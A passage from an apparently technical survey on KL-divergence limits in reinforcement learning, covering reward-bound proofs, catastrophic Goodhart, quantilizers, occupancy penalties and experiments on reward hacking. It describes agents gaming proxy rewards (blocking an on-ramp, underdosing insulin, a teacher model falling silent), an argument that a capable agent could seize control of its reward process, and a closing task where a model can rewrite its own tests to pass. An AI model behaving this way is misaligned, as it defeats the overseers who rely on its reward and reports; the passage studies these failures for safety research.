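The proof uses the fact that the regularized objective, J(π), is at most β · log Z. With the loss minus its reference average as the reward, this bound implies that the average loss rises by at most β · d + σ²/(2β) for every positive β. This expression is smallest at β = σ/√(2d), where it equals σ√(2d).

With σ = 1, the average can move by up to 0.14 at d = 0.01, by 1.4 at 1 nat and by 4.5 at 10 nats. If the loss is normally distributed, some policy reaches the bound exactly. Mroueh applies the bound mainly to rewards, where it limits how much reward any training method can gain at a given divergence. For somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to d.

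The bound suits losses that vary a little on every response, such as wasted time or a quality score. It works less well for rare disasters, because σ is then much larger than the standard deviation. A loss of 1 that occurs once in a million responses has a standard deviation of 0.001, but the smallest σ that meets the definition is about 0.19. A developer who used the standard deviation as σ would conclude that 1 nat of KL could raise the average loss by no more than 0.0014, when the true limit is 0.095.

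### Why no KL limit guarantees dominance

All of these bounds allow some deterioration, and no KL limit above zero can rule it out.

Suppose that each response has a definite value, and that the reference produces at least two different values with positive probability. Let a be the lower of the two. The reference's probability of ending at a or below, p₀ = F_ref(a), is then strictly between 0 and 1. Now build a policy that raises this probability to p₀ + ε, by scaling up every response with value a or less by the same factor and scaling down all the others. Its cumulative probability at a is higher than the reference's, so dominance fails. Its KL divergence is kl(p₀ + ε‖p₀), which for small ε is approximately

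ε² / (2p₀(1 − p₀)).

This goes to zero as ε does. For any positive limit d, however small, there is an ε small enough to fit within it.

The same construction with −ε instead of +ε gives a policy that improves on the reference. Its divergence is the same under the approximate formula, since KL does not depend on which outcomes are worse. For an event with p₀ = 1%, changing the probability by 0.1 percentage points in either direction gives a divergence of about 0.00005 nats, slightly more for the decrease. A limit of about 0.01 nats allows a policy to eliminate the event or raise its probability to 2.7%.

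In real training, the reward determines the direction in which the policy changes, and a perfectly optimized policy dominates the reference on that reward. So when a KL limit appears to make a model safer, the direction of the improvement comes from the reward or the training data, and the KL limit only restricts its size.

### Limits that hold rare events down

Other measures of closeness control rare events much better. The simplest is a cap M on the probability ratio: no response may be more than M times as likely under the learned policy as under the reference. Adding up the responses that lead to a bad event gives

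p ≤ M · p₀.

With M = 10, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can have at most a 1-in-100,000 chance under the capped policy. The cap also limits the KL divergence to log 10, or 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow the disaster 20% of the time. Under the cap, the average of any nonnegative loss is at most M times its average under the reference, even if nobody has identified the loss.

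Jessica Taylor used this property to design quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely and never takes the others, so its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100.

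Quantilizers also have the highest expected utility of any policy that gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, expected utility is highest when the policy gives the maximum allowed probability to the best actions, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1.

The guarantee is weak if the base distribution already carries a substantial hidden cost, because ten times that cost may be unacceptable. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that this cost is small by supposing that people who specify a reward may forget some failures but are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility, and when the quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. With a cap of 2 on each of ten separate decisions, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach 2¹⁰,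 or 1,024. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of its n draws is harmful, so p ≤ n · p₀. With n = 100, the one-in-a-million disaster has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per response. The KL bound for n = 100 is 3.6 nats, which by itself would allow a rate of 31%.

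A chi-squared limit falls between KL and a ratio cap. The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the squared relative change in probability over the reference's responses:

χ² = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any loss can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. For a single bad event, that standard deviation is √(p₀(1−p₀)), so

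p ≤ p₀ + √(χ² · p₀(1−p₀)).

KL, chi-squared divergence and the largest ratio all belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Members of this family differ in how strongly they penalize large ratios, and each can be written on the same scale as KL. The next table sets each limit at log 2, or 0.69 nats, on that scale and gives the highest probability it allows for a bad event:

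| Limit | Event has p₀ = 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 0.69 nats | 28% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 11% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Ratio at most 2 | 2% | 0.0002% | 0.0000002% |

A ratio cap restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. If the reference finds the right answer to a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, the cap must be at least 1,000 to allow a policy that always finds it. That cap also allows every rare harm to become up to 1,000 times more likely. A ratio cap is also harder to check than a KL limit, because the response with the largest ratio may never appear in a sample. Capping the ratio for each token doesn't keep the ratio for the whole response small, since a cap of 1.01 per token allows a ratio of about 145 over 500 tokens.

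Neither a ratio cap above 1 nor a positive chi-squared limit guarantees dominance. The policy in the proof above has ratios as close to 1 as we like, so it satisfies any such limit when ε is small enough.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

So far we have assumed that the loss has a fixed size or a thin tail. Without such an assumption, a KL limit may not bound the average loss at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the corresponding result for rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

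Their theorem is about heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the reward under the reference policy has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. Then for any reward level, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, there is another distribution whose average reward is above that level and whose divergence from the reference is below that limit.

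The proof moves a little probability a long way out. Suppose that the trained reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² under the reference, for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above 10⁶ have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now raise that probability to 10⁻⁵, keeping the shape of the tail. The relevant responses become 10⁷ times likelier, so the KL divergence is about

10⁻⁵ × (log 10⁷ − 1) ≈ 0.00015 nats.

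Each of these responses scores at least 10⁶, so the average reward rises by at least about 10. The rise is about 20, because the average score beyond 10⁶ is 2 × 10⁶ in this distribution. The same gain requires less KL divergence further out in the tail. Giving rewards above 10⁹ a probability of 10⁻⁸ also raises the average by 20, but adds only about 0.0000002 nats.

A thinner tail prevents this. If the probability of exceeding t under the reference is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by about 10 through rewards above 1,000 means giving those rewards a probability of 1%. Their probability under the reference is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the KL divergence is about 9.9 nats, and using even higher rewards to get the same increase does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a bounded KL divergence keeps the average bounded, and any change in the average disappears as the divergence goes to zero.

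They then extend the heavy-tailed result to language models by scaling the probabilities of complete responses, which produces an ordinary token-by-token policy. Suppose the trained reward is true value plus an error, and the error has a heavy tail while true value has a light one. Then some policies have an arbitrarily high trained reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference. Because the divergence is so small, their average true value is about the same as the reference's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing of value, not that the resulting policy causes harm.

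A small KL limit can allow large average losses if losses have a heavy tail, because the same proof applies with losses in place of rewards. If losses above t have probability t⁻² under the reference, a policy within 0.00015 nats of it can have an average loss of about 22 instead of 2. Within 0.0003 nats, a policy can give losses above 10⁹ a probability of 10⁻⁵, which raises the average above 20,000. A ratio cap of 2 would keep the average at 4 or less. Heavy-tailed losses are plausible, since damage from accidents, financial losses and epidemics often follows this pattern. However, these examples show only that such policies exist within the limit. Training would push the policy toward them only if the trained reward favored the responses that cause extreme losses.

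### When KL regularization is enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true value grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, if the error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

Independence matters because the exponential tilt exp((V + error)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(error/β). When V and the error are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so V is distributed as if it were the reward. The optimal policy therefore dominates the reference at every threshold on true value as well as on reward. Light tails are needed for the optimum to exist, because with a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

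In practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, error and true value are probably not independent. Some weaker assumptions seem sufficient but are not. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores responses exactly when their true value is below −1 or above 1. It adds normally distributed errors that average zero to the scores of the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true value above about 1.

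Heavy-tailed error is also a problem for methods that don't use KL. Kwa and colleagues studied a selection rule that, like a quantilizer, keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, including independence, if the error has a heavy tail, raising the threshold brings the average true value back to the reference's. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore gain nothing over the reference, although its ratio cap would still limit the harm.

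Bounding the reward, for example by clipping extreme scores, prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have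 a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is good evidence that the construction in the theorem would not have worked on these models with that search method. The evidence about rarer sequences is weaker, because sampling and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. A light-tailed reward also suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them.

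Two years later, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model by searching directly for token sequences that the reward model overrated. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. The outputs' scores from a second reward model, not used in training, rose at first and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail grew less and the second model's scores leveled off instead of falling.

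The attack was artificial, and the reward model was not given the prompt. The heavier tail appeared in the rewards of a policy during training, whereas the theorem concerns the reward tail under the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalties at the same β, but for any given policy the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The higher-order penalties were therefore stronger, which may by itself explain part of their advantage.

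## How policies close in their actions drift apart in outcomes

A KL limit on complete responses covers everything a chatbot does when it answers a single question. But an agent that drives a car, doses insulin or repairs software makes thousands of choices in a row, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. Two policies can be close at every step and still have very different outcomes, because small changes in behavior can add up over many steps, or one unlikely choice can put the agent in a situation where even the reference policy would perform badly from then on.

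### Small changes add up

Suppose that at every step of a task an agent could take some ruinous action, such as deleting a company's only database. The reference policy takes it with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, and the learned policy with probability 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence at each step is

0.001 · log 10 + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats.

This looks negligible. But the chance of at least one ruinous action in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which grows quickly:

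| Steps | Ruin under the reference | Ruin under the learned policy | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | 1.4 |

The last column uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence over a whole task is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the learned policy reaches. The environment's randomness cancels because its response to an action has the same probabilities whichever policy took it. If ruin ends the task, the learned policy takes about 632 of the 1,000 steps on average, so the divergence over the task is 632 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.89.

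The bound for single bad events still holds if we apply it to this total. At 0.89 nats, the probability of ruin can rise from 9.5% to at most 64%, so the learned policy is almost as bad as its total divergence permits. The per-step figure is misleading because it is 0.0014 nats whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

Agents trained to imitate people have a similar problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator makes mistakes at a rate ε in the situations its demonstrator encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation in which it errs at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. Ross and Bagnell found a training method that lowers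 the bound to Tε, but only for tasks in which the agent can more or less recover from a mistake.

### Comparing where policies spend their time

Instead of comparing the policies' choices in each situation, we can compare how often they get into each situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do this with the occupancy measure:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P_π(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

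The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, that gives later steps less weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs sum to 1, so μ_π is a probability distribution. The average reward per step is then the average of r(s, a) over μ_π. The same holds for any other function of the state and action, including a true value V(s, a) that nobody has written down. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average true value.

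In the database example, suppose that the task continues after the deletion and the data cannot be restored. On average, the reference policy spends about 5% of the 1,000 steps without a database, and the learned policy about 37%. The chi-squared divergence between these two distributions over states is 2.2, which is large even though the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.0014 nats per step.

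Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the reference policy. They count a trained reward as a reasonable stand-in for true value if the two correlate positively over the states and actions the reference visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a reward has a lower average true value than the reference.

In one task, for example, a few computer-controlled cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. The trained reward is average speed, and the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. In ordinary driving, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But an agent that optimizes speed learns to stop a car on the on-ramp forever. This keeps other cars from merging, so highway traffic flows freely, but the cars behind the stopped one never finish their commutes.

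This definition covers only averages. The earlier example is not reward hacking in this sense, because average true value rose even though exploits also rose, from 5% to 13% of responses.

### A lower bound on true improvement

Let ρ be the correlation between trained reward and true value under the reference's occupancy measure, and let σ_r and σ_V be their standard deviations there. Write G for the learned policy's gain in average trained reward over the reference, divided by σ_r. Write H for its gain in average true value, divided by σ_V. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

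H ≥ (1/ρ) · [G − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the learned policy's occupancy measure from the reference's. The learned policy must not visit any pair of state and action that the reference never visits.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, then subtracts ρ times the true value from the trained reward. The remainder is uncorrelated with true value under the reference and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the learned policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any gain in trained reward beyond that amount must come from true value.

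If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the remainder can account for a gain of up to 0.6 standard deviations. If the trained reward rises by 0.9, true value must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the trained reward rises by less than 0.6, the bound is negative and true value may have fallen.

The bound suggests training a policy to maximize its average trained reward minus λ · √χ², with λ = σ_r · √(1 − ρ²). The reference has a χ² of zero, so the best policy under this objective scores at least as high as the reference. The bound for that policy is therefore zero or higher, which rules out reward hacking. In practice designers do not know ρ, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward model with a small squared error on the reference's behavior must have a high ρ.

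The guarantee does not ensure any improvement. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy brings the bound above zero. For every such ρ, they also construct a task in which maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy. The guarantee covers only averages, so it does not establish outcome dominance.

### Why penalties on actions cannot give this bound

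Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no comparable guarantee exists for penalties on the average divergence between action distributions. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence (a family of measures built from probability ratios), and for any fixed rule that converts the divergence into a penalty. For each such penalty, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized objective but has lower true value than the reference.

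The counterexample has four states. In two of them the trained reward and true value agree, which makes the overall correlation positive. In the third state the true value is +1 and the trained reward is −1, and in the fourth the signs are reversed. An agent can move from the third state to the fourth but can never return. The reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and the learned policy is twice as likely to make it.

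With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the reference leaves the third state 1% of the time and the learned policy 2% of the time. The average trained reward rises by 0.083 and the average true value falls by the same amount. The average KL divergence between the action distributions is only about 0.0003 nats per step, so a KL penalty would need a β above 250 to make the learned policy score below the reference. As γ approaches 1, the loss in true value stays about the same while the average divergence shrinks toward zero, so no fixed β is large enough for every such task. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.028, which makes the penalty term in the bound √(0.75 × 0.028) ≈ 0.145. This is more than the gain of 0.083, so the learned policy scores below the reference under an occupancy penalty.

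The action penalty fails because the agent needs to diverge from the reference only until it has moved, but it collects the higher trained reward at every step afterwards. A longer task increases the total reward without requiring any further divergence.

The theorem does not cover a hard cap on the total divergence. If the task stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, the distribution of the final state and action is exactly the occupancy measure. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between two occupancy measures is therefore at most the sum of the per-step divergences, with later steps discounted. In the four-state example, this total is about 0.033 nats and stays close to that value as γ approaches 1. A cap on the total therefore limits how far the occupancy measure can drift, but it does not determine whether the drift is for better or worse.

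### Five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic task and four others:

- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The trained reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The trained reward emphasizes the price of insulin, while true value measures the risk to the patient's health.
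- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The trained reward gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.
- In the chat task, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a small reward model. The scores of a much larger reward model stand in for true value.

In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the reference policy imitates existing controllers, such as a standard model of human driving. Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in large tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator network to tell the learned policy's states and actions from the reference's. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. The researchers call their method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO.

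The table gives the median true value over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
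| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in every task. Action penalties prevented the worst of it, but the resulting policies only about matched the reference in pandemic mitigation and fell slightly short of it in glucose control. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and strength for action penalties in the glucose task, and none had a median above the reference's. Occupancy penalties removed about a third of the health risk in that task and came close to the score of −43.4 achieved by a policy trained directly on true value.

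In the glucose task, the agent learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its action distributions stayed close to the reference's. These small reductions added up, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

In traffic, by contrast, action penalties did nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty. The choice of occupancy measure also mattered. A chi-squared penalty that compared only states reached −10.68 in the pandemic task, but in traffic it scored −2.18, barely better than the reference.

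These comparisons somewhat overstate how well every method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths based on the true value each produced. A designer who could measure true value that well would need a penalty less. The occupancy penalties were also imperfect in practice. In glucose control, the strongest chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave a median of −113, far below the reference, although an exact optimizer would have done no worse than the reference.

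### Single replies and long-running agents

The chat column has no occupancy results because, for single replies, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The prompt is the only state and the complete reply is the only action. Both policies receive the same distribution of prompts, so the ratio between their occupancy measures equals the ratio between their reply probabilities.

This remains true for KL if we treat every token as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. An unusual token stays in the text, so the KL summed over tokens captures all of the difference between the states the learned policy reaches and those the reference reaches. The choice of divergence can still matter. With a chi-squared penalty, the trained chat model won 52 to 54% of comparisons with the reference in all five runs. With a KL penalty, the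 median was similar, at 51.5%, but in one run the model won only 12%.

Agents that use tools change files, accounts and other people's plans. Many sequences of commands can leave a server in the same state, and a command's results may be partly random. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

A developer can still add up the KL over an agent's whole transcript, and a small total would strongly limit how far outcomes could drift from the reference policy's, but the total is unlikely to be small. At 0.001 nats per token, a transcript of 100,000 tokens reaches 100 nats, while 14 nats are enough to turn a one-in-a-million event into a certainty. Much of the total may also come from harmless changes in wording. Comparing occupancy measures over the server's states would exclude those changes,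 but it requires defining the states and estimating how often the agent visits each one.

### Training against the worst plausible true value

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption that the trained reward has correlation ρ with true value under the reference. Many functions meet this condition. For any learned policy, Liu, Sun and Zheng work out which of them would make the policy look worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In the notation used above, the worst case is

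H ≥ ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

Subtracting G² makes the penalty smaller. The learned policy had to change its occupancy measure to raise the trained reward, and this part of the change cannot be used to exploit errors.

With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 0.9, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 under the older bound. The new bound is at least as high for every policy because it is the exact worst case. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, when G = √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so the new bound guarantees larger improvements, but only for policies that the older bound already guaranteed would improve.

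Liu, Sun and Zheng also found a practical flaw in ORPO. Its discriminator received too few updates to detect states that the reference never visits, so the trained policies still visited them. The correlation assumption does not limit how bad those states might be. In traffic, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in such states. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved this, and the new method reduced it to zero in the samples.

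They then measured each policy's worst-case true value, leaving out runs that reached unfamiliar states. Scores are relative to the reference, which has a score of zero:

| | ORPO, true value | New method, true value | ORPO, worst case | New method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
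| Chat | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The new method improved the worst case in all five tasks, often by a large margin, but lowered the true value in three of them. Every worst case is still negative, though. A policy identical to the reference would score zero, so training did not find the best policy even by its own objective. None of these policies is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference.

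A variant of the method assumes that true value is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with unknown weights. This rules out many far-fetched possibilities, and the worst case then rose above zero in traffic (0.20) and pandemic mitigation (0.65). It fell below zero again, to −0.12 and −0.17, when Liu, Sun and Zheng allowed for the features the designers had left out (commute time and political cost).

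### One early departure

A learned policy can also diverge from the reference once, instead of a little at a time, and then behave exactly as the reference would. Suppose a reference driver takes a certain wrong exit one time in 1,000, and the learned policy always takes it. The divergence at the exit is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. After that, the learned policy drives as the reference would on the new road, so the divergence at every later step is zero, however far the car travels in the wrong direction. Each per-step divergence compares the two policies in the situation the agent is already in, so it doesn't measure how rarely the reference would have been there.

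This problem is worse when the reference imitates people whom the designers trust, because a policy can be close to the imitation and still infinitely far, in KL, from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to KL's lack of a triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose a person never takes some action, while the imitation and the learned policy both take it once in 2,000 cases. The learned policy's divergence from the imitation is then zero and the person's is only 0.0005 nats, but the learned policy's divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

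Standard imitation training minimizes KL(person ‖ imitation). This heavily penalizes an imitation for leaving out something the person does, but only lightly for adding something the person would never do. A KL limit during reinforcement learning then keeps the learned policy close to the imitation, including the behavior it added.

### Why novelty gives an optimizer room

The proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unprecedented events explains why even an ideal imitator would have such gaps. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no computer can carry out in full. Each program that might describe how the person acts starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. Programs that predict the person's actions well then gain weight relative to the others.

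Any program that describes the person has a variant that switches, once event E has happened, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The variant needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it, so its initial weight is about 2^−Δ times the original's. As long as E has never happened, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.

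Every program has a twin of this kind. When E first happens, the twins together hold at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking policy. So the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

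If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the limit would be 69 nats for the rest of the task, or an average of less than 0.0001 nats per step over a million steps. The learned policy can also imitate the reference perfectly until E happens and, by the chain rule, still have its whole KL budget left.

More data about the person helps very little, because there are always simple events that have not happened yet. Reaching a certain time step is one such event, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

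The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would do harm. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that it would do harm. They suppose that a capable agent could earn the most reward by taking control of the process that gives it reward, and that people would try to stop it.

They also considered total variation distance as an alternative measure of closeness. They prove that, under a limit on this distance, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

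### The silent teacher

In their experiment with the language model Mixtral, a teacher trained to elicit cheerful replies learned to say nothing. This reproduces the early departure on a small scale.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the standard constant KL penalty per token, but whenever the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the penalty, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a KL budget into the network. At each token, the agent chooses what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the agent's proposed probabilities with the reference policy's until the KL divergence equals that amount.

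With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher made another one-time change besides falling silent. It switched from double to single line breaks, which left room for more turns, and so more rewards, in the same conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts from the different teachers:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
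|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11% | 4% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15% | 29% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% | 14% |

Both trained teachers were clearly worse than the reference by this measure, and the larger budget made the teacher worse and much more monotonous. The judge was a fairly weak model, but the silent transcripts make the result hard to doubt. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four runs with a 10-nat budget, in which the agent had not learned to earn nearly as much reward as in the others. This skews the figures for that budget, which describe what happens when optimization succeeds but not how often it does.

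The experiment also separates total from per-token divergence. Budgets of 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 tokens both average about 0.039 nats per token, yet the teacher with the larger total budget was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues do not claim that their experiment fully supports the theorem. In the proof, the imitator gives weight to the reward-seeking policy because that policy has a short description. Silence is also simple, but for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so this part of the argument remains untested. They also consider Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full effect. They did confirm that a language model is slow to rule out simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify it.

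### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose as their cautious reference an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed earlier. It keeps a list of plausible models of the person it imitates, ranked by weight, which reflects how well each model fits the evidence so far. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns it, and with the remaining probability it asks for help.

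Suppose two models remain on the list. One predicts that the person will turn left with probability 0.7, turn right with probability 0.3, and never stop. The other gives left a probability of 0.5, right 0.4, and stopping 0.1. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. It never stops on its own, because the first model gives stopping a probability of 0.

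If α is small enough, the true model of the person stays on the list forever with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, because dividing by a smaller reference probability can only increase the ratio inside the logarithm. A bound on the first divergence therefore also bounds the second, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

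Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator must eventually ask for help very rarely, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited future. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations do not match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

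That example is tiny, and its list of models was certain to include the right one. For realistic tasks, the cautious imitator has several costs:

- It still lacks a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might overlook the same possibility.
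- A person has to be available whenever the imitator is unsure. If nobody is, the agent must be able to do nothing, and a reward that treats inaction as failure will push it to act whenever its KL budget allows.
- It limits how far the agent can improve on people. Cohen and colleagues expect performance that is "decently-superhuman" at best, because a policy that stays close to human behavior cannot use strategies that no person would try.

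Being cautious about the imitation also doesn't prevent harm from accumulating slowly. If the trusted people delete the database once in 10,000 steps, a policy that deletes it ten times as often has a KL divergence from their policy of only 0.0014 nats per step.

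## What KL penalties have done in language-model training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on imperfect reward models and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true reward. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

Later experiments have used other rewards, such as unit tests and language models' judgments, with conflicting results. In some, a penalty kept training from collapsing, but in others the policy exploited the reward about as thoroughly with a penalty as without one.

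### A puzzle with editable tests

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested KL penalties on a task that makes cheating easy. The model has to combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 2, 29 and 54 to make 56 with 54/2 + 29. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the program that tests it. It is told not to change the test, but its training reward comes from running the solution against the test it returns, so it can earn full reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against the original test and defined the hacking rate as the gap between the two pass rates.

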